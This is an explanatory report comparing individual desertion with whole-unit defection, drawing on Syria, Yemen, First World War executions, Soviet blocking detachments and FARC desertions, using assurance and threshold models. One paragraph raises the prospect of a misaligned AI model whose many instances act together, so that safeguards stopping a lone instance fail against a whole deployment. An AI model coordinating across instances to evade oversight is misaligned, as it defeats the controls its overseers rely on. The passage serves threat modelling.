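# Individual desertion and the defection of whole military units, and what the difference implies for AI systems

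## Deserters, defectors and units that change sides

Soldiers who no longer want to serve an army can leave it in two main ways. In desertion, a soldier leaves alone, by failing to return from leave or walking away from his post at night, and becomes a fugitive from military law. In unit defection, a commander changes allegiance and takes his troops with him, along with their officers and weapons. The two differ in the risks each person runs and in what the army loses.

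The Arab uprisings of 2011 led to both individual desertions and the defection of whole units. *For Money or Liberty*, a study of Syrian deserters for the Carnegie Middle East Center (Ohl, Albrecht and Koehler, 2015), quotes a former conscript who first tried to leave the army by going home on leave and staying there. His mother and brothers asked him to go back. In Yemen, General Ali Mohsen turned against President Ali Abdullah Saleh in the spring of 2011, and members of his division and other troops followed him. His forces then faced loyalist troops who served mainly under the president's son, until the Gulf states brokered a deal that ended Saleh's rule, according to *Why some (but not all) Middle East militaries stand by their leaders*, an April 2016 article in The Washington Post.

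The damage also differed. Ohl and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 100,000 soldiers had deserted the Syrian military by July 2014. Desertion and casualties together cut its active strength from 295,000 to 120,000 in three years, but it did not collapse. In Yemen, according to The Washington Post article, the defection of entire units hastened the fall of the government and nearly dissolved the state's armed forces. Two countries are weak evidence for a general rule, and President Bashar al-Assad of Syria had help that Saleh lacked, since Hezbollah and pro-regime militias filled gaps in his forces. But the contrast is large enough to make it worth asking whether soldiers left individually or with their units.

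### Who decides, and where they go

A soldier deserts when he decides on his own to leave military service without permission, wherever he goes afterwards. An individual defector is a deserter who then joins the other side. In a unit defection, a commander decides to take his whole unit to the other side, along with its weapons and chain of command.

Mutiny, surrender and coups are distinct from desertion and defection. Mutiny is collective disobedience by soldiers or sailors against their own officers, and mutineers may stay where they are. Soldiers who surrender stop fighting and give themselves up as prisoners, but they do not start serving the enemy. A coup is an attempt by officers or other insiders to seize the government rather than leave its service.

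Two questions sort these acts: who takes the decision, and where do the people go?

| | Stay in place | Go home or abroad | Become prisoners | Join the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides for himself | Refusal of an order | Desertion | Surrender by one soldier | Individual defection |
| A group of equals agrees | Mutiny | Desertion in company | Surrender by agreement | Individual defection in company |
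| A commander decides for his troops | Coup, if he turns them on the government | Flight of a unit | Surrender of a garrison | Unit defection |

Some cases fit these rows poorly. Coup plotters are often equals who agree among themselves and then give orders to their own troops, so a coup belongs in two rows. A commander may also disobey at the head of his army without turning on anyone. Hundman and Parkinson (2019), in *Rogues, degenerates, and heroes*, recount how the German general Heinz Guderian asked Hitler in December 1941 for permission to withdraw from the Moscow area, was refused, and led his army in retreat anyway. They conclude that researchers should study an individual's disobedience apart from collective events such as mass desertion and unit defection. Guderian's retreat supports this conclusion, because the motives that lead an officer to defy one order explain little about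 whether he would fight for the enemy.

### How authors use the words

Writers on the subject use different terms for related acts. Nussio and Ugarriza (2021), in *Why Rebels Stop Fighting*, define desertion as unauthorised exit from an armed organisation, which is close to the definition above. They note that scholars of terrorism tend to write about "disengagement", scholars of wars between states about "surrender", and scholars of civil wars about "defection".

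Ohl and colleagues define a deserter as someone who leaves before his service ends, and a defector as someone who leaves for a political cause. In practice they speak of defection when someone leaves and fights for the opposition, or when a high-ranking officer leaves, because they take such an officer's service to have involved a deeper commitment to the regime. They would therefore call a colonel who quits and lives quietly in Jordan a defector. If the distinction depends instead on who makes the decision, he is a deserter, like the conscript who stayed at home.

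Their distinction suits their question, which was how outside governments might weaken Assad's army without adding fighters to jihadist groups. What a soldier plans to do after leaving matters a great deal for that question, but less for understanding whether an army loses people individually or as whole units. The colonel and the conscript each left alone, and the rest of the army stayed in place.

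Arabic usage adds to the confusion. Most of the deserters whom Ohl and colleagues interviewed called their decision *inshiqaq*, literally a splitting away, as did soldiers who announced their departure on social media. The usual English translation is "defection". The conscript on home leave objected that the word did not really describe what he had done, which was to leave the army. A count of Syrian "defections" based on translated statements can therefore mix men who joined the rebels with men who went home.

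Other authors use broader categories. *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty* (Albrecht and Ohl, 2016) describes three options for soldiers ordered to suppress mass unrest. They can exit, by staying in barracks or going into exile; resist, by fighting for the challenger or staging a coup; or stay loyal and use force. A private who joins the rebels and a general who brings them a division both count as resisting, but Albrecht and Ohl's explanation still distinguishes them because it rests on the separate interests of commanders and subordinates. BTI Blog's *Militaries Hold the Key to Power in a Dictator's Endgame* goes further and counts organising a coup as military defection. In an article for *Political Science Quarterly*, Albrecht lists coups, mutinies, officer defections and mass desertions as types of insubordination. He distinguishes these types partly by rank, where Ohl and colleagues use political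 purpose.

### Generals without troops, and other hard cases

Manaf Tlass, like Ali Mohsen, was a general with close ties to the regime he left. He was a brigadier general in Syria's Republican Guard, the elite force that protected the regime, and the son of a former defence minister. In early July 2012 he crossed into Turkey and went on to Paris. Ohl and colleagues report that 23 officers defected with him. *General Manaf Tlas ‘defects’ from Syria army* (Morocco World News, 2012) described him as a brigade commander, but his brigade does not seem to have followed him.

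Tlass brought no unit with him, and Ohl and colleagues count his departure among those that drew attention only as symbols. He had little to bring by then, because his Guard command had ended in February or March of that year, according to Stratfor's *A Critical Defection in Syria* (2012). In *The influential Syrian general who could bear Assad no more*, Chulov, Borger and Willsher (2012) add that the security services had watched him closely at his Damascus home since March, when word of an earlier plan to defect leaked and he had to drop it. They report that he arrived on the Turkish side in a party of two cars. Tlass later said that French special forces had helped him escape, according to RNZ's *Defector was helped by France* (2012).

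The day after the news broke, Schenker (2012), in *What The Tlass Defection Means to Assad*, judged that the operational effect on the general's own unit might be inconsequential, though he thought the effect on the uprising could be significant. A pro-Assad website, which DW's *Military commander flees Syria* (2012) quotes, claimed that the escape had no impact on the regime. The website had every reason to say so, but on the narrow matter of the unit an analyst at a Washington institute expected much the same. (DW's own article has Tlass both defecting and committing a "desertion" within its opening lines, which gives some idea of how loosely people use these words.)

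*Syrian General Confirms He Has Defected* (2012) reports that later that month Tlass confirmed his defection in a television broadcast and said that members of the Syrian army should denounce the regime's crimes. He was appealing to soldiers he could no longer command. His case is an individual defection if publicly siding with the opposition counts as joining it. The officers who left with him count as 23 separate departures, even if someone planned them together, because officers without their troops are not a unit.

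One detail of his story doesn't fit anywhere in the table. An opposition figure told Chulov and colleagues that Tlass had decided very early to defect and had contacted the Free Syrian Army, the main rebel force at the time, whose people advised him to stay and help from the inside. The claim rests on one partisan's word, but if it is true, Tlass was an infiltrator for more than a year, helping the other side without leaving his own, and became a defector only when he left.

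A squad whose members leave together is harder to classify. Suppose that eight soldiers at a checkpoint agree to walk away tonight, plan together and protect one another on the road. Albrecht, Koehler and Ohl (2016) argue that even ordinary desertion is best understood as something a soldier coordinates with the people closest to him, who persuade him to act on his opinions, so coordination is a poor test of unit defection. A more useful test is whether a soldier who stays loyal to the government has to defy his own commander. In a unit defection he does, but a soldier who refused to leave the checkpoint with the others would be disobeying nobody. The eight are therefore deserters who left together. They would be a small defecting unit only if their sergeant ordered them to join the enemy and they went because of that order.

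The same test applies to a larger group that crossed into Turkey in July 2012. The Los Angeles Times' *Syrian general among 85 troops defecting to Turkey, media say* (2012) reported that at least 85 soldiers, including a general and six other officers, brought 300 relatives and sought asylum. So many families cannot have arrived together by chance. If the general commanded these soldiers and told them to go, they left on a commander's decision. If they had found one another through friends and cousins, they were deserters who travelled together. Either way, soldiers who seek asylum abroad have not joined the other side.

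A commander's surrender of his garrison clearly meets the test for a commander's decision, because he decides, everyone obeys, and the enemy gets the weapons. But the men go into captivity and do not change sides. If the captor gives back their rifles and sends them out to fight under their old officers, the surrender becomes a unit defection. If he recruits them from the prison camp one at a time, each recruit is an individual defector.

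### Why acting together is difficult

Much of the difference between leaving alone and leaving as a unit comes from two general obstacles to joint action.

In a collective-action problem, a group would gain if enough members acted, but each member does better by holding back. Suppose ten households share a private road full of potholes, and every £100 a household pays for repairs is worth £30 to each of the ten. If they all pay, each spends £100 and gets £300 of benefit. But a household that keeps its £100 loses only £30 of benefit, whatever the neighbours do, so each is £70 better off not paying and the road doesn't get repaired.

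Nussio and Ugarriza, who studied desertion from the FARC, a Colombian rebel army, apply this reasoning to armed groups. Such groups typically fight for things like security or independence, which everyone enjoys once they are won, so a calculating member would rather let others take the risks. Armed groups counter this with pay and protection for members only, the appeal of the cause, and punishment. The same logic also protects an army from its own discontented soldiers. A whole battalion might be glad to be rid of a brutal colonel, but the first man to act against him is the most likely to be shot. Nussio and Ugarriza note that free riding may be less of a problem in small cells, where one member can make a real difference.

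In an assurance problem, each person would act if sure that enough others would, and holds back only from doubt about them. Suppose ten people want to play football on a wet evening, but each will come only if sure that the other nine are coming. Nobody is trying to profit from the others' effort, because a player who stays at home misses the match. They may still all stay at home. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will, and for each of these players it is nine.

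The two problems differ in what a person would do if he knew for certain that everyone else would act. The householder would still keep his money, but the footballer would turn up to play. Mending the road therefore requires a fee or a fine, while the match requires only a round of messages that the players believe. In a barracks the two problems look identical from outside, because a soldier who would join an uprising once half the company had joined turns out for morning parade just like one who would stay in his bunk and enjoy the results.

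A conscript who deserts while on leave doesn't need anyone else to go first, so his threshold is zero. A commander who takes a division over to the other side has to motivate his soldiers to join him and coordinate their actions. He is well placed to do both because he can reward and punish them, and his order lets each soldier guess what the others are about to do.

People have begun to ask similar questions about AI systems, because one AI model can run as many copies at once. An instance is one running copy, with its own task and its own context (the text and files it has to work from). A deployment is all the instances of a model that a developer or customer is running. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned model might cause harm through one instance acting alone or through many acting together, and precautions that stop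 a lone instance may not stop a whole deployment.

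## Why a soldier alone usually stays

A soldier who wants to leave an army by himself has to choose between the life he has there and a gamble on getting out. Four quantities describe the choice. Let p be the chance that the army catches him, including the chance that a comrade reports him before he starts. Let E be the value to him of a successful escape, C the cost of the punishment if he fails, and S the value of staying. He leaves if

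(1 − p)·E − p·C > S

The left-hand side is the expected value to the soldier of deserting. S is usually negative for anyone who is considering it.

If E = 20, C = 100 and S = −10, the left-hand side becomes 20 − 120p, which is greater than −10 only if p is below 25%. If the army catches 30% of those who run, running is worth −16, so the soldier stays. If it catches 20%, running is worth −4, which is still a loss but a smaller one than staying, so he runs.

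Rearranging the formula gives (E − S)/(E + C) as the highest risk of capture he will accept. The table shows how this limit changes.

| Case | E | C | S | Highest risk he accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20 | 100 | −10 | 25% |
| Punishment twice as bad | 20 | 200 | −10 | 14% |
| Life in the unit much worse | 20 | 100 | −40 | 50% |
| Staying as bad as being caught | 20 | 100 | −100 | 100% |
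| Punishment slightly worse, and resentment of it | 20 | 110 | −20 | 31% |

In the fourth case, the soldier would leave even if he were certain to be caught, which is roughly the position of a man who expects to die in tomorrow's attack. The last case matters most for the evidence on executions. A soldier suffers C only if the army catches him, but he lives with S for certain. In the example, lowering S by one point encourages him to leave as much as adding four points of punishment deters him. A penalty that frightens soldiers can therefore increase desertion if it also makes them hate the army.

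The numbers are invented, and soldiers in combat don't do this arithmetic. A soldier's decision depends on what he believes about each of the four quantities, and he may be badly wrong about all of them.

### When others leave too

The value of p depends on how many others desert, because the patrols can't follow everyone. Suppose it is 30% for one man but falls to 20% if half the battalion goes on the same night. The soldier in the example, who would stay if he were alone, then leaves with the others. But if every man in the battalion has the same numbers and expects the rest to stay, they all stay, even though they all want to go.

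Desertion is mainly an assurance problem, because each man who escapes keeps the benefit himself. A soldier who stays in barracks doesn't get to be home with his family when others desert.

The benefit of bringing down the regime is different because a soldier receives it whether he leaves or stays. Suppose the regime's fall would be worth 50 to every soldier, and one man's departure raises the chance of it by one in ten thousand. That adds 0.005 to the value of leaving, against a possible loss of 100. Whatever the other soldiers achieve is on both sides of the formula, so it cancels out. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and people are tempted to free-ride on it.

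"The deserter's collective-action problem" can mean several things. Soldiers who all want to leave may all stay because they doubt one another. It is mostly wrong to say that they stay because each hopes others will desert so that he doesn't have to. A weak version of that explanation holds when men leave in sequence. The first few face the full 30% risk and those who follow face less, so everyone would rather be in the second wave. Soldiers can remove that difficulty by agreeing to leave at the same time.

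A soldier may also desert because he will share in a victory whether or not he fights for it. In that case the deserter is the free rider, and the army he leaves has the collective-action problem. The claim holds in full only for soldiers who want to overthrow their government, because each of them takes a risk for a result that everyone enjoys.

The assurance problem arises only if soldiers are safer escaping in larger groups, and a deserter may be safer alone. Two hundred men on a road are easier to spot from the air than one man in civilian clothes, and a government may send aircraft after a battalion but not after a private.

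### How one person can decide the outcome

Soldiers also differ in how many others they need to see desert before they will. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much such differences matter. He imagined a crowd of 100 potential rioters, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window whatever the others do. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. But if the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one rioter, because nobody would be willing to be second.

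The two crowds are almost identical, but anyone who read about the two evenings would think the first was a mob and the second was a peaceful crowd with one vandal. The size of a riot is therefore poor evidence of how angry people were.

The formula shows where a soldier's threshold might come from. Suppose the risk p starts at 30% and falls by one percentage point for every ten men who leave. The soldier who accepts a risk of up to 25% joins once more than 50 have gone. A slightly more miserable comrade, with S at −17, accepts a risk of almost 31%, so he leaves first. Small differences in how men feel about the army can therefore greatly change when they leave. Whether anyone follows the first man depends on whether another soldier will accept the slightly lower risk that remains.

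The economist Timur Kuran used thresholds to explain why the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he argued that people who disliked these governments hid it because speaking out was dangerous. Since the public seemed to accept the regime, each of them overestimated how much support it had. Once some people protested openly, others found it safer to show what they thought, and governments that had looked secure for decades fell within months.

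Kuran's account is hard to test. Nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so it fits both a quiet year and a revolution, and he accepted that such upheavals would keep surprising people. His account also implies that an army can infer little about a battalion's loyalty from its obedience.

A cascade of desertions also requires news to travel faster than the army can respond. Rioters in a square can see one another and join in within minutes. But if three men slip away from a barracks at night, the rest learn about it at roll call, by which time the sentries are probably on alert and the chance of being caught, p, has gone up.

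### The chance of being caught

Armies differ greatly in how many runaways they catch. The economist Daniel Chen's working paper *The Deterrent Effect of the Death Penalty* reports that the British army in France and Flanders caught nearly all of them during the First World War. Military police and barriers stood behind the front. Few soldiers spoke much French, and civilians could go to jail for helping deserters. Most absentees were under arrest within two weeks. Chen compares about 44,400 courts martial for absence or desertion with an estimated 55,400 deserters, which suggests that the army caught at least 80%. At an 80% capture rate, running is worth −76 to the soldier in the example.

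About 1% of British soldiers deserted in that war. In the American Civil War, 14% of Union soldiers deserted, and the Union army caught only 40% of them and almost never executed those it caught. The formula predicts this contrast, but the two armies differed in so many ways that the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

Comparing soldiers within one army is more informative, because they face the same penalties. In *Desertion, Terrain, and Control of the Home Front in Civil Wars* (2014), Theodore McLauchlin found that soldiers on the Republican side of the Spanish Civil War were more likely to desert if their hometowns lay in hill country. Deserters often head for home, and hill country is hard for an army to police, so a man from the hills had a better chance of staying hidden. Hill towns may also have differed from the lowlands in politics or in how people made a living, which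 could explain part of the gap. But the finding suggests that whether soldiers stay depends on where they could run to as well as on how closely they are guarded.

### What harsher punishment achieves

British generals of the First World War were sure that executions prevented desertion. Sir Neville Macready, the army's former adjutant-general in France, said that "if you abolish the death penalty you might as well abolish the army". Some evidence supports this view. Australian troops were exempt from the death penalty and had the highest rate of absence, as Chen (2012) notes in an early draft of the same study. In the Second World War, when British deserters no longer faced execution, so many men deserted that in 1942 the army wanted the penalty back.

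Chen found a better test in the army's inconsistent use of the death penalty. Its courts sentenced over 3,000 soldiers to death, but commanders executed only about 12% of them. The others went back to the trenches, usually with a prison term or hard labour to serve after the war. The army kept these commutations quiet but made executions as public as it could. Officers read out the sentence on parade, and the firing squad usually came from the condemned man's own battalion. Soldiers therefore heard about executions but almost never about reprieves.

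If chance decided which condemned men were executed, the period after a reprieve shows what would have happened without an execution. Chen found no connection between the decisions and a man's rank, age or Irish ethnicity, or his unit's casualties or record of desertion. The order of executions and reprieves within a unit also looked random. He then used police lists and trial registers to see how soon after each execution or reprieve the next soldier in the same division went absent.

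The published version, Chen (2025), concludes that executions did not strongly deter later desertions. The working paper calls the evidence mixed and adds that any deterrence came from a division's general rate of executions rather than from its most recent execution.

The results were more striking for Irish soldiers, whom Chen identified by surname. His analysis includes 466 death sentences given to Irish soldiers. After the army executed an Irishman, Irish soldiers accounted for 19% of the next absences, compared with 11% after the execution of a British soldier and 13% after a reprieve. The risk of a further absence in the division rose two- to threefold. Chen's explanation is that many Irish soldiers doubted the army's right to command them, so the execution of a comrade made them resentful rather than afraid. This is the case in the last row of the table, where a harsher punishment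 makes a soldier more likely to desert.

The study measures the effect of one more execution in an army where every recruit had heard that desertion could mean death. According to Chen's early draft, a regular infantry division saw about 2.5 executions a year, and other divisions saw fewer. Soldiers also believed the penalty was far more certain than it was. Official figures give 7,361 trials for desertion and 2,004 death sentences, so if the army carried out these sentences at its usual rate, it shot about 3% of the men it tried. A soldier who already expects to be shot if caught learns little from another execution. The army might still have lost more men to desertion if it had openly abolished the penalty, but the evidence counts against the generals' practice of shooting particular men as an example to their units.

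Other armies put the threat directly behind the front line. Lyall and Zhukov (2023) cite an estimate that nearly a third of all armies in conventional wars since 1800 have fielded some kind of blocking detachment, a unit that stops its own soldiers from running away. *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War* (Lyall and Zhukov, 2025), the final version of their research, measures the effect in the Soviet army of the Second World War. Officers of the NKVD, the Soviet security police, served inside its divisions and could punish deserters without a tribunal. From September 1941 they also commanded blocking companies of roughly 100 ordinary soldiers each.

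Lyall and Zhukov tracked 1,048 divisions month by month and compared losses when more or fewer of these officers were present. Doubling the number of officers was associated with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the share of troops missing in action, a fall of 0.06 points in recorded desertions, and a rise of 0.52 points in the share killed. For an average division, that means about two fewer men missing and three more dead each month. The share of soldiers who won medals for bravery also fell, by 0.34 points. Lyall and Zhukov take this as a sign that coercion made even keen soldiers cautious, because men who feared punishment for any departure from orders did only what they were told.

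The NKVD sent more officers to divisions where it expected men to run, which would tend to hide a deterrent effect, so the true effect on flight may be larger than estimated. Those divisions also had the most contact with the enemy, so more of their men would have died anyway. The analysis adjusts for the normal level of losses in each division, battle and month, but it may not account for a division receiving extra security officers just before a costly assault. Better record-keeping could also explain part of the pattern, though not the fall in medals, because a clerk who knows that a man died won't list him as missing.

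Two divisions that fought side by side near Leningrad in the autumn of 1941 show how the threat worked. They had similar numbers and equipment, but the 168th had 57 NKVD officers and the 90th had one. An officer recalled that checkpoints on the roads stopped groups of deserters heading for Leningrad and sent them back to the front. In the 90th, troops ignored orders to counterattack and some soldiers took off their uniforms. A checkpoint on the road that everybody must use can stop a crowd that scattered patrols would lose track of. Blocking detachments therefore raise the risk for a lone deserter and take away much of the safety in numbers that would have led others to follow him.

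Lyall and Zhukov found the same pattern in 526 land battles from 75 wars between 1939 and 2011. Armies with blocking units had fewer missing soldiers but more casualties, and they lost more men for each enemy they killed or wounded. Countries that used such methods were less likely to win. Losing probably explains some of the use of blocking units, since a government that is already losing has more reason to post guards behind its own troops. Even so, these results offer little support for the practice.

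### When an army starts to give way

If soldiers watch one another for signs of resolve, news of surrenders in one place should lead to more surrenders elsewhere. Lehmann and Zhukov (2017), in *Until the Bitter End*, looked for this pattern in 597 battles from 82 wars between states, fought from 1939 to 2011. A soldier considering surrender faces much the same choice as a deserter, which is whether to stay in a bad position or take a gamble.

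Lehmann and Zhukov call the soldiers' difficulty a collective-action problem, but by this report's definitions it is an assurance problem. In their model, a soldier gains from fighting only if enough of his comrades fight too, and he would fight if he were sure that they would.

One study found that soldiers surrendered in larger numbers when more of their own army had surrendered in earlier battles of the same war. The effect was nearly as strong when the earlier prisoners came from other armies that had fought the same enemy. For a typical summer battle on the Soviet side in the Second World War, the study's model predicts about 69,000 surrenders with no earlier prisoners and about 297,000 with 300,000 earlier prisoners, roughly the Soviet loss at Smolensk in 1941.

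Earlier surrenders might predict later ones only because a losing army produces both. To test this, Lehmann and Zhukov tried to predict surrender from past deaths and injuries, and from the ratio of enemy losses to friendly ones. Neither predicted it, which makes contagion more believable, though casualty figures don't capture everything that can go wrong for an army. Encirclement and hunger can last from one battle to the next and produce surrenders in each. The best-fitting version of the model also gave old and recent surrenders about equal weight, which looks more like a reputation that builds up over a long war than a panic spreading on fresh news.

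Troops were more likely to surrender after senior officers in their own army had done so, perhaps because they no longer took the remaining commanders' threats of punishment seriously. Surrender spread when the enemy had ratified the Geneva Conventions, which protect prisoners of war, but earlier surrenders had no detectable effect in the roughly 30% of cases where it had not. Soldiers seem to have followed others in surrendering only when they had some reason to think they would be safe afterwards.

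The FARC in Colombia is an example of an armed group that weakened over several years. Nussio and Ugarriza used government records of more than 19,000 members who deserted between 2002 and 2017, and compared the group's traditional areas, where it had long been active, with the rest of the country. Desertion in the traditional areas roughly doubled in the three months after the army killed a senior leader or rescued prominent hostages. It also rose when the group earned less from cocaine, because cocaine was its main source of income and paid for food and equipment. These setbacks lowered S in the formula.

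The Colombian government meanwhile tried to raise E by offering amnesty and help in starting a civilian life. Its large publicity campaigns at Christmas in 2010, 2011 and 2012 had no measurable effect on the number of deserters. FARC commanders told their fighters that the army would question and then kill anyone who surrendered, and a fighter who believed this had little reason to accept the amnesty.

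Nussio and Ugarriza expected the FARC's control over its members to loosen as the group declined. The Colombian military's interviews with deserters gave no clear sign that those who fled became less likely to be caught, but they showed that punishment became harsher. One woman had seen 13 executions in her unit between 2005 and 2012, at least seven of them for attempted desertion. After the army killed the FARC's top leader in November 2011, a commander ordered a subordinate to kill anyone who tried to leave, without a hearing.

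The threat did keep some people from leaving for a time. One man said he had stayed because he feared execution and harm to his family. But all the interviews were with people who eventually left, so they can't show how many others the threat stopped from ever leaving. The threat also led some members to desert, because commanders executed people over minor mistakes or rumours and these members expected to be next. Two left together after one was ordered to kill the other.

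## What interviews with Syrian deserters found

The Syrian regime began executing soldiers who shirked orders to suppress demonstrations as early as April 2011, within weeks of the first protests, according to Ohl and colleagues. That November, the public radio programme The World broadcast an interview with a deserter who had served in the Damascus suburbs. He said that commanders told his unit to shoot at more than 40 demonstrations, and that militiamen would have shot any soldier who refused. He fired, and did not know whether he had killed anyone. The reporter pointed out that Libya's rebels had held Benghazi, while a Syrian deserter who couldn't reach Turkey had nowhere to hide.

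A deserter can choose when to leave, whereas a soldier who refuses to fire does so in front of his officers. Holger Albrecht, Kevin Koehler and Dorothy Ohl, the political scientists behind the Carnegie study, interviewed Syrian deserters and published the results in several papers. The papers draw on overlapping sets of interviews, so they are best read as one body of work.

### Whom the researchers reached

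The Carnegie study draws on interviews conducted in 2014 and 2015 with about 90 former military personnel. Nearly all were Sunni Arabs, and most had left the military between late 2011 and early 2013. According to the three researchers' summary for Good Authority, a political science website, the interviewees were between 26 and 66 years old and had served for between one and 44 years. About half were conscripts and half volunteers. Almost a third were privates, and the most senior was a major general. The army had sent two-thirds of those surveyed to put down the uprising.

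Nobody has a list of Syrian deserters from which to draw a random sample, so the researchers used snowball sampling, in which each interviewee puts them in touch with others. According to their *Online Appendix*, they started in Jordan with two human rights organisations, a contact in Syria and a network of volunteers. People there didn't want to be recorded, so the interviewers typed notes. They began by asking each man how he had got to Jordan. Deserters in Lebanon felt particularly vulnerable at the time, so local assistants with contacts among them handed out an anonymous questionnaire. The researcher conducted six interviews there over Skype because security concerns prevented travel to the border town of Aarsal.

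About 60 people answered the questionnaire, so each person moves a percentage by nearly two points. The respondents also differ from the army as a whole. Conscripts made up the vast majority of Syrian soldiers but only half of the interviewees. Syrian men become liable for service at 18, but the youngest interviewee was 26, so the sample includes none of the teenagers who were in the barracks when the protests began.

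Interviewers asked respondents whether they had left alone or in a group, and the possible answers for a group included "the whole battalion". Ohl and colleagues do not report how many people chose each answer, although those counts would be the most direct way to separate individual desertion from unit defection. They do report that soldiers mostly deserted individually and that there were no mutinies.

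### How many left, and why the army held

The estimate of up to 100,000 deserters by July 2014 is less certain than it looks. It is the top of a range that starts at 20,000 in Gaub's *Syria's Military* (2014). Gaub gives this range as 15 to 50% of the original force, but it is roughly 7 to 34% of the 295,000 active personnel in 2011. In their summary for Good Authority, the researchers omit "up to" and write that an estimated 100,000 left.

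Active strength had fallen by 175,000, to 120,000, by 2014, but that doesn't show how many soldiers deserted. Even the highest estimate of desertion accounts for less than three-fifths of the fall. Casualties explain some of the rest, and draft dodging explains more. The estimate leaves out recruits who never reported for duty, and an army shrinks faster when nobody replaces the soldiers it loses.

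Armies have survived losses on this scale before. Gaub puts desertion at 20 to 30% in Napoleon's Grande Armée and on both sides of the American Civil War, though Chen's figure for the Union army is only 14%, so these comparisons are rough as well. Gaub sees desertion as an individual decision that need not damage an army's ability to fight. She considers it far more dangerous when whole units break away, as they did in Libya in 2011, and calls this disintegration. As of July 2014, she saw no sign of it in Syria.

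At least 70 senior officers also announced their departure between June 2011 and March 2013, mostly on social media. About half were colonels. Many held staff posts in infrastructure and logistics, so they may have been hard to replace but had no battalions to bring with them. Ohl and colleagues conclude that these departures had little effect on the army's cohesion because most of the officers took no part in combat.

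The best-known cases were similar. Hassan Hamada, a fighter pilot, flew his MiG-21 to Jordan in June 2012 and asked for asylum, so the air force lost one man and one aircraft. Muhammed Faris, the first Syrian in space, denounced Assad and went to Turkey. The regime lasted another twelve years, although such cases persuaded many observers that its end was close. Riad Hijab, Assad's prime minister until he fled in August 2012, said that the regime was falling apart and controlled only 30% of the country.

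The regime also acted to keep its remaining units intact. According to Gaub, it disbanded several brigades that were short of men and locked down others it considered vulnerable. It fought mostly with the roughly 50,000 troops it had always meant for internal repression, including the Republican Guard and the 4th Armoured Division. She argues that desertion even strengthened the army's cohesion, because its most committed members stayed.

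However, desertion removes only people who want to leave and can, so those who remain include people who want to leave but can't, as well as those who are committed. The interviews contain several examples of soldiers who stayed for reasons unrelated to commitment.

### The soldier who asked fifteen others

One deserter told fifteen fellow soldiers, all of them Sunnis, about his plan to leave. Only one joined him. The others said they were worried about security or expected to be discharged soon.

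Both reasons fit the formula for a lone soldier's choice. A conscript with two months left to serve can wait, so the value of staying, S, is close to zero. If S rises from −10 to 0 in the earlier example, the highest risk he will accept drops from 25% to about 17%. Many conscripts had a discharge date to wait for, because the government had cut compulsory service from 21 months to 18 in March 2011. One interviewee said the army kept conscripts past that date, in which case some of those who waited were not discharged when they expected.

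The case also suggests that doubting one another is not the only reason soldiers stay. The deserter was definitely going and invited fourteen people to join him, and all of them refused. Perhaps each would have gone if he had known that all fifteen would, which the deserter could not promise. But a soldier who expects his discharge within weeks has a reason to stay however many others leave. Ohl and colleagues say that experiences like this were typical, and that Sunni soldiers rarely if ever acted together against officers from the Alawi sect, to which the Assad family belongs.

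Sect mattered less than many outsiders expected. Of the deserters who answered the questionnaire, 89% rejected the statement that members of a unit should share the same religious beliefs, and 74% said that others in their unit had been close personal friends in March 2011. Albrecht, in an article from the American University in Cairo, described an officer corps dominated by Alawis above conscripts who broadly represented Syrian society, so the army looked likely to split between officers and conscripts.

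They had far less trust in their commanders. Almost 80% disagreed that they had trusted their immediate superior in March 2011. They were recalling this after deserting, which may well have made their memories more negative. Still, the gap between the two answers is wide, and it matters for unit defection. A soldier who distrusts his captain will hide any plan to desert from him, and may suspect a trap if the captain proposes taking the company over to the rebels.

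Mistrust between sects grew as the war went on. The regime spread a sectarian account of the uprising, and Sunni soldiers became afraid to talk about it near Alawi comrades, any of whom might inform on them. Personal friendship sometimes overcame this fear. One Sunni conscript often discussed politics with a close Alawi friend who supported the regime, and neither reported the other. After deserting, the conscript phoned his friend to offer condolences for a brother killed in Damascus. But it is hard to extend this kind of trust to a whole company.

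### What officers stood to lose

Senior officers lived much better than their soldiers and gave up most of their privileges if they left. One told the interviewers he would lose a good salary, several cars and a beautiful farm. An air force colonel said he had earned 40,000 Syrian pounds a month and received a fifteen-day holiday in France. Most interviewees reported monthly incomes between 10,000 and 25,000 pounds.

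For such a man, S may be above zero even in a civil war he dislikes. If S is +10 in the earlier example, the highest risk he will accept is about 8%. If life in the army is worth as much to him as a successful escape, he will accept no risk, and he may look completely loyal even though he doesn't care about the regime.

Officers who did escape received little lasting financial support. One colonel received 475 Jordanian dinars a month (about $670) when he first arrived in Jordan, but this soon fell to 150. Another received two payments from Saudi Arabia and then nothing. A third said that officers still in Syria had wanted to leave until they saw how those abroad were living. If he was right, the hardship of those who left early discouraged others from following.

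The published accounts differ on whether anyone offered officers money to leave. According to the summary for Good Authority, no respondent reported being offered money to desert or join the opposition. Ohl and colleagues, writing at about the same time, say that some high-level officers left after promises of financial gain elsewhere. They also quote a colonel who said that Arab governments encouraged officers to defect in 2011 and 2012. The first statement may cover only the questionnaire, while the second may draw on the longer conversations. About 15% of respondents said the regime had offered them a cash bonus to stay.

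In the lower ranks, the main divide was between volunteers and conscripts. When deciding whether to leave, 82% of the volunteers worried about supporting their families without army pay, compared with half of the conscripts. The army had also helped many volunteers move up in society. Of 29 volunteers surveyed, 25 had much more education than their fathers, compared with 15 of 32 conscripts.

The government raised military pay in March 2011 and June 2013, and made a one-off payment in early 2015. Food prices rose at an estimated annual rate of up to 169% in some months, so the pay raises barely made up for inflation. One non-commissioned officer had secretly taken a second job. Pay gave ordinary soldiers little reason to stay, and the researchers found that the loss of a small salary didn't stop people who had seen the repression firsthand from deserting.

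### What bribes could buy

The war gave officers new ways to make money. Soldiers paid them to avoid night patrols, to get leave or to serve in a particular area. Some officers sold fuel, and others apparently sold weapons to the rebels they were fighting. A member of one rebel group said in 2012 that the group had obtained about 40% of its weapons and ammunition through deals with the regime, whose officers sold "not because they love the revolution, but because they love money". Rebels had an interest in making the regime look corrupt, but former officers described similar trades.

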